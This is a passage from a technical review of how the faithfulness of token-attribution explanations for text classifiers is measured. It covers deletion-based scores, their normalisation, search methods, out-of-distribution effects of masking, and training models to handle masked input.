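*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared five other methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and found that they also did badly on the same test. On SST-2, integrated gradients and LIME had a mean Kendall correlation of 0.29. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which both approximate Shapley values, had a correlation of only 0.04. The highest figure was 0.50, between integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP, which is built on integrated gradients. If methods had to agree with each other to pass, most would fail, and those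 that share a calculation would be the most likely to pass.

Madsen and colleagues' verdict is slightly too strong, because disagreement between two methods puts a lower bound on the error of the worse one. A correlation of 0.04 means that Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP put about 48% of token pairs in opposite orders. If there is one true ordering, exactly one of the two methods is wrong about each of those pairs, so at least one method is wrong about at least 24% of all pairs. This does not show which method is worse, and agreement gives no such bound, since two identical rankings can both be wrong. In the OR model, leave-one-out gives both words zero, and a gradient would do the same if the output had levelled off at 0.9. The two methods would then agree, but both would miss the only words that mattered.

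Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people judge which explanations match their intuition for the case, but this again measures plausibility.

### The circle, and a way of reading it

To find R*, an evaluator needs a procedure that identifies the tokens the model used. Attribution methods are supposed to do this, so the procedure would need checking just as they do. Cai and colleagues call this the paradox of explanation evaluation. Building a model that displays its own reasons does not solve the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that a claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" must be proved, and they cite attention as an example, which some researchers once considered inherently interpretable.

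This circularity has exceptions. Steenhoek and colleagues knew for certain that some models had not used the faulty line, and researchers can build data or models for which they know the answer in advance. But such knowledge covers very little of R* for an ordinary prediction by an ordinary deep network.

We can observe everything about the OR model's behaviour, yet R* can still be empty, contain one word or contain two. This is awkward for the view, suggested by the points above, that R* exists and we only need a better way to measure it. Cai and colleagues write in that spirit when they describe the ground-truth attribution as the quantity that attribution methods try to estimate.

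Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed and comes down to which axioms one prefers. Neely and colleagues also doubt that a single ideal ranking exists for every prediction. If they are right, no method will find R* until someone defines more exactly what it should contain.

Whether a network has a reference set, and whether anyone can find it, depends on the question asked. "Which single words, when replaced by a mask, lower the probability by more than 0.1?" has a definite answer, which takes 201 runs of the model to find for a 200-word review. "What is the smallest set of words that is enough for the verdict?" also has a definite answer, though several sets may tie for smallest, but 200 words have about 10⁶⁰ subsets, too many to try. Carter and colleagues instead remove features step by step, which is feasible but can miss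 a smaller set. "Which words did the computation go through?" is probably closest to what most people mean by "relied on", but in a transformer every word's vector passes through every layer, so it is not clear what would count as an answer.

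## What does deleting the top-ranked tokens measure?

A deletion test removes the top-ranked tokens, runs the unchanged model on the remaining text and records how much the output changes. If the model relied on those tokens, the probability of the predicted class should fall. The test needs no annotators or access to the model's weights, which partly explains why most measures of faithfulness are versions of it.

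The test became popular in image recognition. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, complained that people could judge heatmaps only by eye. In one of their examples, a heatmap that covers the whole of a handwritten 3 looks reasonable but does not show what distinguishes the 3 from an 8. They proposed altering the image region by region, from the most relevant to the least, and measuring how quickly the classifier's score declined. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method they had helped to propose, did better by this measure than plain gradients on three collections of photographs.

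DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced the two most common scores for text, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets. They called the measurement of faithfulness an open question and did not claim that their scores were the best.

### The procedure and the scores

The steps are much the same in every version:

1. Run the model on the full text x and note the predicted class and its probability, f(x).
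2. Rank the tokens with the attribution method under test.
3. Take out the top k tokens, E_k. A replacement rule determines what goes in their place, such as nothing, a mask symbol or another word.
4. Run the same model again and note the probability it now gives to the class from step 1, even if another class has overtaken it.
5. Repeat for other values of k and average the results.

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the top k tokens are missing:

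comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without E_k)

A high value means that the deleted tokens influenced the prediction. Sufficiency is the fall when the model sees nothing but the top k tokens:

sufficiency = f(x) − f(E_k alone)

Here a low value is good, because it means the selected tokens are enough to produce the prediction. The value is negative if the model is more confident in its prediction when given only those tokens than when given the whole text.

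*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) describes the usual practice as averaging each score over deletions of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. In a ten-word sentence, if the software rounds up, the first three deletions each remove only the top-ranked word, so this word counts for far more than the rest.

Other researchers count deletions instead of measuring probabilities. The decision-flip score is the fraction of tokens that must be deleted, in ranked order, before the predicted class changes. Lower is better, and a text whose class never changes scores 1. A cruder version deletes only the top token and checks whether the class changes. With recent attribution methods, the class changes in at most 14% of cases, so this check cannot distinguish between most rankings.

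Samek and colleagues' own score is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Plot the probability against the number of deletions, and the AOPC is the average gap between the starting level and the curve:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_{k=0}^{L} [ f(x) − f(x without E_k) ]

where L is the number of deletions. If the replacement rule involves chance, as when random words fill the gaps, each term is an average over many draws. Shanklin and colleagues write this into their version of the formula, which makes it plain that the score belongs to a ranking and a replacement rule together. The term for k = 0 is always zero, so some researchers leave it out and divide by L. This gives a higher number for the same ranking, and AOPC figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

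Deletion and insertion curves present the same information in another way. The deletion curve shows the probability as tokens are removed one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and a smaller area under it is better. The insertion curve starts from a blank input and shows the probability as tokens are added back in the same order, and a larger area is better. Over the same values of k, average comprehensiveness is f(x) minus the average height of the deletion curve, and average sufficiency is f(x) minus the average height of the insertion curve.

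Two other metrics use the attribution values, not just their order. One correlates each token's attribution with the probability after deleting that token alone, then reverses the sign of the correlation. The other, called monotonicity, deletes tokens cumulatively and correlates each token's attribution with the probability just before that token is deleted. Both require one model run per token, an average of 193 runs on IMDB film reviews, compared with five for comprehensiveness.

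### The same three words in two orders

Suppose a two-class model gives the ten-word sentence "A clumsy, tedious and charmless comedy about two feuding brothers" a probability of 0.95 for "negative". Ranking C starts with "clumsy", "tedious" and "charmless", and deleting these words one after another lowers the probability to 0.70, 0.40 and 0.30. Ranking D starts with the same three words in reverse order, and deleting them lowers the probability to 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30. Keeping only the top one, two or three words gives probabilities of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.92 for ranking C and 0.60, 0.78 and 0.92 for ranking D.

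| Score | Ranking C | Ranking D | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness at 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 | higher |
| Sufficiency at 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 | lower |
| Mean fall over three deletions | 0.48 | 0.35 | higher |
| AOPC, dividing by L + 1 | 0.36 | 0.26 | higher |
| Mean height of deletion curve | 0.47 | 0.60 | lower |
| Mean height of insertion curve | 0.87 | 0.77 | higher |
| Decision flip, as a fraction of ten words | 0.2 | 0.3 | lower |

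Comprehensiveness at 3 is the same for both rankings because their top three words are the same. Ranking C, which puts the most influential word first, does better on the scores that use every step. If the reference set is exactly these three words, the two rankings have the same precision at 3, so it is correct for their comprehensiveness at 3 to be equal. If the reference is an ordering, the mean fall is more useful.

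### From a fall in probability to the reference set

None of these formulas mentions R*, the tokens the model relied on. To use comprehensiveness as a proxy for similarity to R*, one has to assume some connection between the two. The simplest assumption that works is

f(x) − f(x without E) = g(|E ∩ R*|)

where |E ∩ R*| is the number of reference tokens in the deleted set E, and g is a function that increases with each one. Comprehensiveness then puts any two sets of the same size in the same order as precision does.

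This requires strong assumptions. Deleting a token outside R* must leave the probability unchanged, and deleting one inside R* must always lower it, regardless of which other tokens are already missing. All tokens in R* must also have the same effect.

Redundancy breaks the second condition. The OR model outputs 0.9 if a review contains "superb" or "excellent", so a ranking with "superb" first and "excellent" last scores zero until the final deletion. So does a ranking that puts both words at the bottom.

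Real texts often repeat words. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) give the example of a medical abstract about aliskiren, a blood-pressure drug. The top 20% of tokens according to DeepLIFT, a relative of the gradient methods, included several copies of "aliskiren" and of small words such as "from" and "in". Deleting these tokens gave a comprehensiveness of 0.813, while deleting a random 20% gave 0.853, with both scores adjusted for the model's output on a blank input. Zhao and Aletras suggest that the random selection scored higher because it covered a wider variety of words.

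Interactions between words cause a different kind of error. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model with two pairs of features, in which each pair counts only when both members are present. For example, such a model might add 0.7 to its output if a review contains both "laughed" and "aloud", and 0.3 if it contains both "well" and "paced". The Shapley values are 0.35 for each word in the first pair and 0.15 for each in the second, so a sensible ranking is "laughed", "aloud", "well", "paced". Deleting the words in that order lowers the output by a cumulative 0.7, 0.7, 1 and 1, a mean of 0.85.

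The order "laughed", "well", "aloud", "paced" scores better, with falls of 0.7, 1, 1 and 1 and a mean of 0.925. Yet it ranks "well" above "aloud", even though "aloud" matters more than twice as much. It scores better because, once "laughed" is gone, deleting "aloud" has no further effect, while deleting "well", from the other pair, increases the fall.

This error shows up when we measure sufficiency. With only the top two words present, the output is 0.7 for the first ranking and 0 for the second. This is a good reason to report both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, although it doesn't settle what to do when they favour different rankings.

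The third condition, equal effects, fails in almost any model, and comprehensiveness at a fixed k also ignores the effect sizes that the attribution method assigned. Zhao and Aletras object that comprehensiveness treats all deleted tokens equally. Two methods that select "like" and "movie" get the same result even if one scores "like" far higher and the other scores "movie" higher. AOPC depends on the order of the tokens but not on the size of the difference between their scores.

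They also describe a news article for which integrated gradients gave nearly equal scores to all the tokens. Deleting the top-ranked 20% gave a comprehensiveness of 0.186, slightly less than the 0.194 for a random ranking. The attribution could still be faithful, because if the model does weigh its tokens about equally, the top fifth contains little more of the evidence than any other fifth.

Despite these failures, deletion scores carry some information about faithfulness. Chan and colleagues measured diagnosticity, which is how often a score rates a ranking from an attribution method above a random one. They assumed that the method's ranking is very likely to be more faithful. For BERT, diagnosticity averaged 77% for comprehensiveness, 74% for sufficiency and 68% for the decision-flip fraction. It was only 8% for the check that deletes a single token, but most pairs tie on that check and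 a tie counts as a failure, so the low figure doesn't mean that the check rates random rankings higher.

The 77% probably overstates how well the deletion test works. Two of the attribution methods in the experiment, LIME and leave-one-out, work by deletion, so the test favours them. Distinguishing a method from random scores is also easier than choosing between established methods, which is what people use the test for.

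### Deleting tokens in part

To make the test respond to the size of the scores, Zhao and Aletras replaced hard deletion with soft erasure. Every token stays in the text but loses part of its embedding. For each number in the embedding of token i, a random draw determines whether it stays or becomes zero:

x_i′ = x_i ⊙ e_i, with each entry of e_i equal to 1 with probability q_i and 0 otherwise

Soft comprehensiveness uses q_i = 1 − a_i, where a_i is the token's attribution score on a scale from 0 to 1, and soft sufficiency uses q_i = a_i. Each BERT embedding has 768 numbers, so in the comprehensiveness test a token with a score of 0.9 loses about 691 of them and a token with a score of 0.1 loses about 77. The test uses the scores of all the tokens, so there is no k to choose.

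Across four datasets and five attribution methods, the soft version raised the average diagnosticity of comprehensiveness from 0.394 to 0.529 and of sufficiency from 0.349 to 0.462. It did worse on only two datasets, one for comprehensiveness and the other for sufficiency. In the aliskiren example, it also reversed the result, giving DeepLIFT 0.984 and random scores 0.351.

Three of these four averages are below 0.5, the score expected from a coin toss, and soft comprehensiveness is barely above it. Ties may partly explain this, because Zhao and Aletras count any rise in probability as a fall of zero. Their experiment did not include LIME or leave-one-out, which may be one reason hard comprehensiveness did so much worse than in Chan and colleagues' study.

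A more serious problem is that a method can change its result just by giving higher scores overall. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, studied a variant for large language models that keeps or blanks each embedding as a whole, so the expected number of words kept in the sufficiency test is the sum of the attribution scores. On IMDB reviews, DeepLIFT kept about 20 words and had a soft sufficiency of 0.087, where higher is better. Random scores kept about 80 words and got 0.132, more than any established method in the comparison, because the model had more text to work with.

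Their remedy is to raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average matches a target π:

(1/n) · Σ_i a_i^α = π

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 would keep 37% of the words on average. Raising them to the power α = ½ gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which would keep 53%. The ranking stays the same, and every method now keeps the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

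With this control, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency for both language models in the study, as they should. But they still beat three of the eight attribution methods on comprehensiveness for one model and two for the other. The methods generally beat random scores only when π was above one half. Huang and Chan do not know whether this is because the models need a lot of context for the task or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

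The correction makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it does not address redundancy. In the OR model, blanking "superb" still has no effect as long as "excellent" remains.

### Comparing two models

Researchers also use deletion scores to compare classifiers. They apply one attribution method to two models and take a higher average score to mean that a model's explanations are more faithful, or even that the model is more interpretable. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared AOPC across models.

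*Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) shows why this is a mistake. It compares BERT with RoBERTa, which has a similar design but a different training procedure. The two models detected toxic comments on Wikipedia almost equally well, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7. The paper's own score is one minus the decision-flip fraction, averaged over texts and expressed as a percentage, so higher is better. With integrated gradients as the attribution method for both models, BERT scored 30.4 on this measure and RoBERTa 11.8.

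For 86% of the comments, RoBERTa's classification stayed the same no matter how many tokens Crothers and colleagues masked. For BERT, the figure was 9%. These comments score zero, however good the ranking. About 91% of the comments in the data were not toxic, and removing words from such a comment is unlikely to make it toxic. RoBERTa's low score may therefore reflect a reasonable response to missing words.

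If the figures all describe the same comments, RoBERTa's average score on the 14% whose verdict changed must have been about 84 to produce its overall score of 11.8. BERT's average on the 91% that changed would be about 33. The overall gap therefore comes from how often the verdict changed, and is little evidence about the quality of the rankings. These averages don't show that RoBERTa's rankings were better, since they cover different comments.

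A high score can even be a sign that the classifier is fragile. In one news report about a recall vote in Venezuela, replacing "vote" with "election" made a BERT classifier switch its answer from world news to business news. This is a successful adversarial attack, a small edit that causes a wrong answer without changing the correct one. Masking "vote" caused the same switch, but the deletion test gives the ranking a good score for it. Crothers and colleagues suggest calling the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking" instead of faithfulness.

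Edin and colleagues show that the problem arises even with correct explanations. They take two linear models, each with four features, all present. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both output 1, and the weights give the correct ranking. Deleting the features in that order gives a mean fall of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second model scores higher only because it relies mostly on one feature.

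Their solution is to compare each score with the lowest and highest that any ordering of the same tokens could achieve for that model and text:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both correct rankings then score 1. For texts of up to 12 words, Edin and colleagues found the limits by trying every order. For longer texts, they used beam search, which builds an order one token at a time and keeps only the most promising partial orders at each step. Keeping five partial orders was usually enough, although news articles required 1,000. With five, a 100-token text took about a minute on a fast graphics processor.

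The limits differed greatly. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the RoBERTa model and poor for the BERT model.

Normalising changed the order of the models much more than the order of the attribution methods. Edin and colleagues report Kendall correlations between the rankings before and after:

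| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

A correlation of 0.25 means that about three in eight pairs of models changed order. The stability of the methods' ranking is less surprising, because normalising only shifts and stretches the scale for one model and one text, so it cannot reorder the methods there. Only their averages over many texts can change order.

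Some differences between models remained after normalisation. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model violates assumptions that most attribution methods share, such as that features are independent, but they have not tested this.

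Normalising also leaves the original assumption in place, because the upper limit is the best possible score on the deletion test, which the most faithful ranking may not reach. In the model with the pairs "laughed"-"aloud" and "well"-"paced", the possible scores run from 0.65 to 0.925. The ranking by Shapley values scores 0.85, which normalises to only 0.73.

### Searching for the best score

Computing the upper limit already involves searching for the order with the highest score. One could present the order this search finds as the explanation and use no attribution method.

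Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) did something close to this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Their Parallel Local Search runs ten searches in parallel, each starting from a random set of tokens of the permitted size. Each search repeatedly proposes an untried neighbouring set, runs the model on it and moves to it only if the score improves. The method then returns the best set found. Each explanation takes about 1,000 runs of the model, and Hase and colleagues gave the other methods the same budget.

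They tested it with BERT on six text datasets. It improved on the second-best method by up to 5.4 percentage points in sufficiency and 17 in comprehensiveness. The 17-point gain was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, where it reached a comprehensiveness of 72.8, compared with 52.0 for LIME.

The most revealing competitor was random search, which draws sets of tokens at random, scores each set and keeps the best. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by as much as 21.5 points. Random search does not model which tokens matter or use earlier attempts to guide later ones. It has an advantage because it directly optimises the quantity that the test measures.

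Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, optimise the insertion and deletion curves without a new search for every input. They leave a trained classifier unchanged and attach a second network that scores every feature. During training, they draw k at random, keep the k highest-scoring features and replace the rest with something uninformative. The second network learns scores that keep the classifier's probability for its original class high. Choosing the top k is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient, so they use a smooth approximation with random noise. After training, each explanation takes a few milliseconds.

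So far they have tested the method only on images. They measure faithfulness as the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. Averaged over four image classifiers, the method scored 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, whose inventors introduced the two curves, and 0.374 for integrated gradients. The method came first on three of the classifiers but fifth on the other, an older network called VGG16. Training on the test's own target therefore doesn't guarantee the best score, since the second network has to predict the important features without trying out deletions on the image in question.

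A single ranking also cannot always contain the best set of every size. Suppose a model looks for the phrase "3 out of 10" and, failing that, for words such as "dull". If only one word can stay, the best choice is "dull", but if four can stay, it is "3 out of 10", which leaves out "dull". Møller and colleagues prove that the best ranking contains the best set of every size, but only by assuming that each best set includes all the smaller ones. They admit this is unrealistic for many models but reply that anyone who shows a single heatmap makes the same assumption. Parallel Local Search avoids the problem by finding a separate set for each size, but those sets may not form a ranking.

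A set found in this way may exploit the test, but in one sense it must also be a true explanation of the model. If deleting five particular words lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.10, that is a fact about the model, however the words were found. A search is the right tool for finding the small deletion that would change the output most, and LIME is only an indirect way to find it.

It is much less clear that the model relied on these words to classify the intact text. A search that tries 1,000 altered texts will pick out any on which the model behaves oddly. On Evidence Inference, a collection of reports on clinical trials, the sets from Parallel Local Search had an average sufficiency of about −21, meaning the model was on average about 21 points more confident when given a few fragments of a report than when given the full report. The search may have removed evidence that pointed the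 other way, or it may have found fragments that happen to produce extreme outputs.

Hase and colleagues have some evidence for the second possibility. They trained additional models on texts with most of the words missing, so that such fragments would be familiar. High scores were then harder to find, and random search's comprehensiveness on BoolQ dropped from 55.8 to 31.6. They conclude that search methods seem to succeed on ordinary models partly because strange inputs easily push the model's confidence towards 0 or 1. They still recommend optimising the scores, provided the model has had this extra training.

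Møller and colleagues offer several arguments that their method does not merely exploit the test. Small amounts of noise in the image have little effect on its explanations, but randomising the classifier's weights changes them completely, so the method isn't just outlining the main object. It also kept its lead over two rivals when the deleted pixels were replaced with zeros, blur or noise. But Møller and colleagues used the same three replacements in training, so this last check is not independent. The first two checks are independent, but a method could pass both and still pick out the wrong features.

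A high score on the deletion test is some evidence for an attribution method's rankings if the method never used the test, but not if a search chose the tokens for their score. In that case, it shows only that the search succeeded in finding high-scoring tokens.

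## Does the output fall because evidence is gone or because the input looks strange?

Deleting "dull" from a film review removes evidence, but it also produces a text unlike those in the training data. If the probability of "negative" then falls from 0.95 to 0.60, either the missing word or the unfamiliar input could be the cause. Hooker and colleagues raised this objection in 2019, in the paper that introduced ROAR, a test that retrains the model after the deletion. Hase and colleagues make the same point about drops in performance on out-of-distribution inputs.

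The objection treats the fall as a sum of two parts. Let x′ be the text after the deletion, and let p(x′) be the share of texts with these remaining words that belong to the predicted class. Then

f(x) − f(x′) = [f(x) − p(x′)] + [p(x′) − f(x′)]

The first bracket is the lost evidence and the second is the model's error on an unfamiliar input. If the remaining words justify a probability of 0.85, only 0.10 of the fall comes from losing "dull", and the other 0.25 is error. The deletion test measures only their total, 0.35.

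*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which the output collapses even though the remaining features support the class almost as strongly as the full input did. A poor explanation then gets a high score. In the paper's experiments, plain deletion sometimes rated random explanations above good ones.

### Hase and colleagues' reply

Hase and colleagues accept that a model might have given a different output if x′ had been familiar, but that would be a different model, trained on different data. They argue that the cause is unambiguous for the actual model, because replacing the tokens changed its output. In the equation, p(x′) describes film reviews, not the classifier, so the classifier's behaviour contains no separate "lost evidence" part to recover.

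Hase and colleagues still object to out-of-distribution inputs, for a different reason. People who are told that a word was important expect to find out how the model learned to treat it as evidence. The answer should depend on the training data, not on the random seed (which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples) or the model's prior (the tendencies that its design and settings give it before training). Using Jacovi and Goldberg's term, they call an explanation "socially misaligned" if it conveys a different kind of information from the kind people expect.

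One example from the literature is a BERT model that learns to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain a prediction, a deletion test replaces the word with the mask symbol and compares f(word) with f(mask). Since every text has only one word, f(mask) is the same number in every test. The dictionary does not contain the mask symbol, so the training data does not determine the model's output for it. Suppose two training runs with different seeds both give "superb" a probability of 0.95 for "positive", but one gives the mask symbol 0.50 and the other 0.90. Comprehensiveness, the drop in probability when the word is masked, is then 0.45 for the first model and 0.05 for the second, although both learned the same thing about "superb".

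This argument depends on what people expect, which Hase and colleagues infer from the standard description of such explanations, not from a survey. A developer could also reply that the seed affects the model's predictions on ordinary reviews too, and that an explanation of one model should include its quirks. That reply is fair for quirks that affect real reviews, but much weaker for a quirk that affects only how the model responds to the mask symbol, which reviewers don't type.

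If the output falls partly because evidence is missing and partly because the input looks strange, a better test might be able to estimate the first effect for the existing model. But if Hase and colleagues are right, evaluators can only choose a replacement rule that disturbs the model less or change how the model is trained.

### What to put in the gap

Hase and colleagues compared five replacement rules on SST-2 and on SNLI, where the model decides whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each dataset, removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured how much accuracy fell. The choice of tokens did not depend on the rule, so they attribute differences in accuracy to how strange each rule makes the input.

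| Replacement rule | What the model receives | Accuracy on the altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | A shorter text, in which later words move up | Up to 4.7 points below the attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | Zeros in place of the token's embedding | Up to 10.5 points below the mask symbol (BERT, SST-2) |
| Mask symbol | The mask symbol in place of the token | Among the best two |
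| Attention mask | The original text, with no attention to the deleted tokens | Among the best two |
| Language-model filling | Words that BERT or RoBERTa considers likely | Often more than 10 points below the best rule |

The attention mask sets the deleted tokens' attention weights to zero and rescales the others so they still add up to one. Unlike removal, it leaves the remaining tokens in their original positions. The mask symbol's advantage is that BERT and RoBERTa both learn to handle it during pretraining. For models trained in the ordinary way, Hase and colleagues recommend either the attention mask or the mask symbol.

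The poor result for language-model filling deserves less weight. For the other rules, Hase and colleagues made ten random deletions per text and took the majority of the model's ten predictions. Filling was so slow that they used only one deletion per text, which gave a decisive word fewer chances to remain in the input. A filled-in word can also introduce new evidence. If BERT turns "a superb film" into "a terrible film", the classifier should change its answer, but Hase and colleagues count the change as an error even though the new text is ordinary.

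Filling has an obvious appeal, since it produces text that looks real. But Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, identify a flaw that would remain even with a perfect language model. They studied input marginalisation, a variant of leave-one-out that Kim and colleagues proposed in 2020. It masks token i, gets likely replacements from BERT and averages the classifier's output over them. In terms of probabilities, the score is

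a_i = f(x) − Σ_w P(w | rest of text) · f(x with w in place of token i)

The original word is one of the candidates w. If BERT gives it probability q, then f(x) has weight q in the average, so the score can be at most 1 − q.

In a sentence about people preparing "hot air balloons" for take-off, BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, "air" 0.9877 and "balloons" 0.9628. If scores are differences in probability, these words cannot score above 0.0003, 0.0123 and 0.0372, however the classifier uses them. The published method compares log-odds instead, so these exact limits do not apply, but the effect is much the same. Pham and colleagues gave the classifier's last layer random weights three times, and the three words' scores stayed near zero each time.

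Such words are common. BERT's first guess was the original word 49% of the time in film reviews, 59% in sentence pairs from SNLI and 65% in longer reading-comprehension passages. When it guessed correctly, it gave the word an average probability between 0.81 and 0.86.

Filling can fail on the earlier model that gives 0.9 to any review containing "Kane". When "Kane" is masked in "Citizen Kane", BERT will almost certainly put it back, so the one word that determines the output scores about zero. Filling does avoid unrealistic texts that contain "Citizen" without "Kane", but the score then mostly reflects how predictable the word is in English rather than how the classifier uses it.

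Input marginalisation's scores generally depend on the classifier, except for predictable words. When Pham and colleagues randomised the last layer of sentiment classifiers, 62% of the method's scores changed sign, compared with 71% for leave-one-out by removal.

They also found that a deletion test favours attribution methods that use the same replacement rule. They deleted words one at a time, up to 20% of the text, and measured the area under the curve of the model's output, where lower is better:

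| Dataset and rule used in the test | Input marginalisation | Leave-one-out by removal |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, removal | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| SST-2, filling by BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| SNLI, removal | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| SNLI, filling by BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method scores best when the test handles the gaps left by removed tokens the same way the method does. Kim and colleagues reported that input marginalisation was better, but their test filled the gaps, and they did not include leave-one-out by removal in the comparison. Pham and colleagues point out that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are open to the same bias.

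Strange inputs may not matter much for leave-one-out methods, which delete one word at a time. Pham and colleagues found that deleting a single word lowered accuracy by only 1 to 5 points on their three datasets. LIME's copies of the input, which lack about half the words, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Filling in the gaps improved LIME slightly in retraining tests. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency often delete at least as many words as LIME, so strange inputs are more likely to affect them than they are to affect leave-one-out.

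### Making gaps familiar

The other remedy is to train the model on texts with gaps, as Hase and colleagues did for the additional models in their search experiments. Their method, Counterfactual Training, adds a second copy of each text to its training batch. The copy has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens.

Hase and colleagues defend keeping the label even when the remaining words suggest the opposite class, as when "not superb" loses its "not". They argue that the model can detect that something is missing, so the best it can do is estimate the label from what is left, allowing for the possibility that a missing word would have changed it. This estimate is p(x′) in the earlier equation. If training succeeds completely, the second bracket becomes zero.

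Accuracy fell by an average of only 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, with results ranging from a loss of 1.5 points on Evidence Inference to a negligible gain on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. But BERT's accuracy on SNLI texts with gaps improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacement rules almost vanished.

Counterfactual Training, which teaches the classifier to handle gaps in its input, can also change which attribution method looks better. One comparison on SNLI was between LIME and Anchors, a method that searches for a few words that nearly always preserve the prediction. On the ordinary models, LIME had a sufficiency of 20.0 and Anchors 11.9, where lower is better. On the models with Counterfactual Training, LIME scored 27.1 and Anchors 31.0, so LIME was better.

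Training deletes tokens at random, but the test deletes the tokens that an attribution method selects. Matching the two completely would require computing explanations during training, which could take 1,000 times as many runs of the model, and the explanations would keep changing as the weights changed. Hase and colleagues tried a limited version of this, and the resulting models seemed less robust than models trained on random deletions.

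Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, also train on random deletions, but then check whether the selected deletions resemble what the model saw in training. They leave half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. The added masking matters because models such as RoBERTa are usually pretrained with only 12% or 15% of tokens masked, and may lose the ability to handle the mask symbol when fine-tuned on a new task.

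Applying this to RoBERTa on 16 datasets did not reduce accuracy on intact texts. Training needed up to about twice as many passes through the data, and the larger of the two RoBERTa models sometimes failed to train properly on two synthetic datasets.

The first check uses texts in which every token is masked. The only information left in such a text is its length, so a model that handles masking properly should do at least as well as one that always guesses the most common class. Ordinary models did worse than this baseline, but models trained with masking did not.

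The second check is a statistical test called MaSF, which compares the model's internal vectors for a text with those for randomly masked validation texts. A low p-value means the text is probably out-of-distribution. Madsen and colleagues ran the test on texts masked according to each attribution method, and only the models trained with masking passed consistently. They acknowledge that the test can reject the assumption that a text is in-distribution but can never confirm it.

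One way to compare attribution methods is to mask the top 10% of tokens, recompute the scores on the masked text, mask the next 10% and so on, recording accuracy at each step. Recomputing helps when tokens are redundant. Once "superb" is masked in the OR model's review, leave-one-out gives "excellent" its full score. But the result then describes a method applied repeatedly, not the single ranking that a user sees.

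The final score compares the method's accuracy curve with the curve for random masking. A score of 0 means the method does no better than random, and 100 means accuracy drops immediately to its level on fully masked text. Some methods have a signed version, which ranks tokens that oppose the class last, and an absolute version, which ignores whether a token supports or opposes the class. The table shows results for SST-2 and for bAbI-2, a synthetic question-answering dataset.

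| Attribution method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 40.4 | 96.3 |
| Gradient times input, absolute | 23.5 | 92.0 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −12.2 | 65.7 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 45.3 | 98.3 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6 | 136.3 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 54.9 | 96.3 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | 136.0 |
| Beam search | 187.3 | 139.2 |

Signed methods can score above 100 because masking only the words that support the correct class pushes the model towards a wrong answer, which lowers its accuracy below what it achieves on a blank text.

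Madsen and colleagues conclude that masking-based methods are the most faithful, which they expected because their models can handle masks. Their experiment cannot separate this explanation from the bias that Pham and colleagues found, because leave-one-out and beam search use the same replacement rule as the test. Beam search even ranks tokens by optimising the test score. Madsen and colleagues also did not measure how faithful the methods were without the special training, because they consider the test invalid for ordinary models. It is therefore still unknown whether the training itself makes explanations more faithful.

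### Keeping the explanation out of the training

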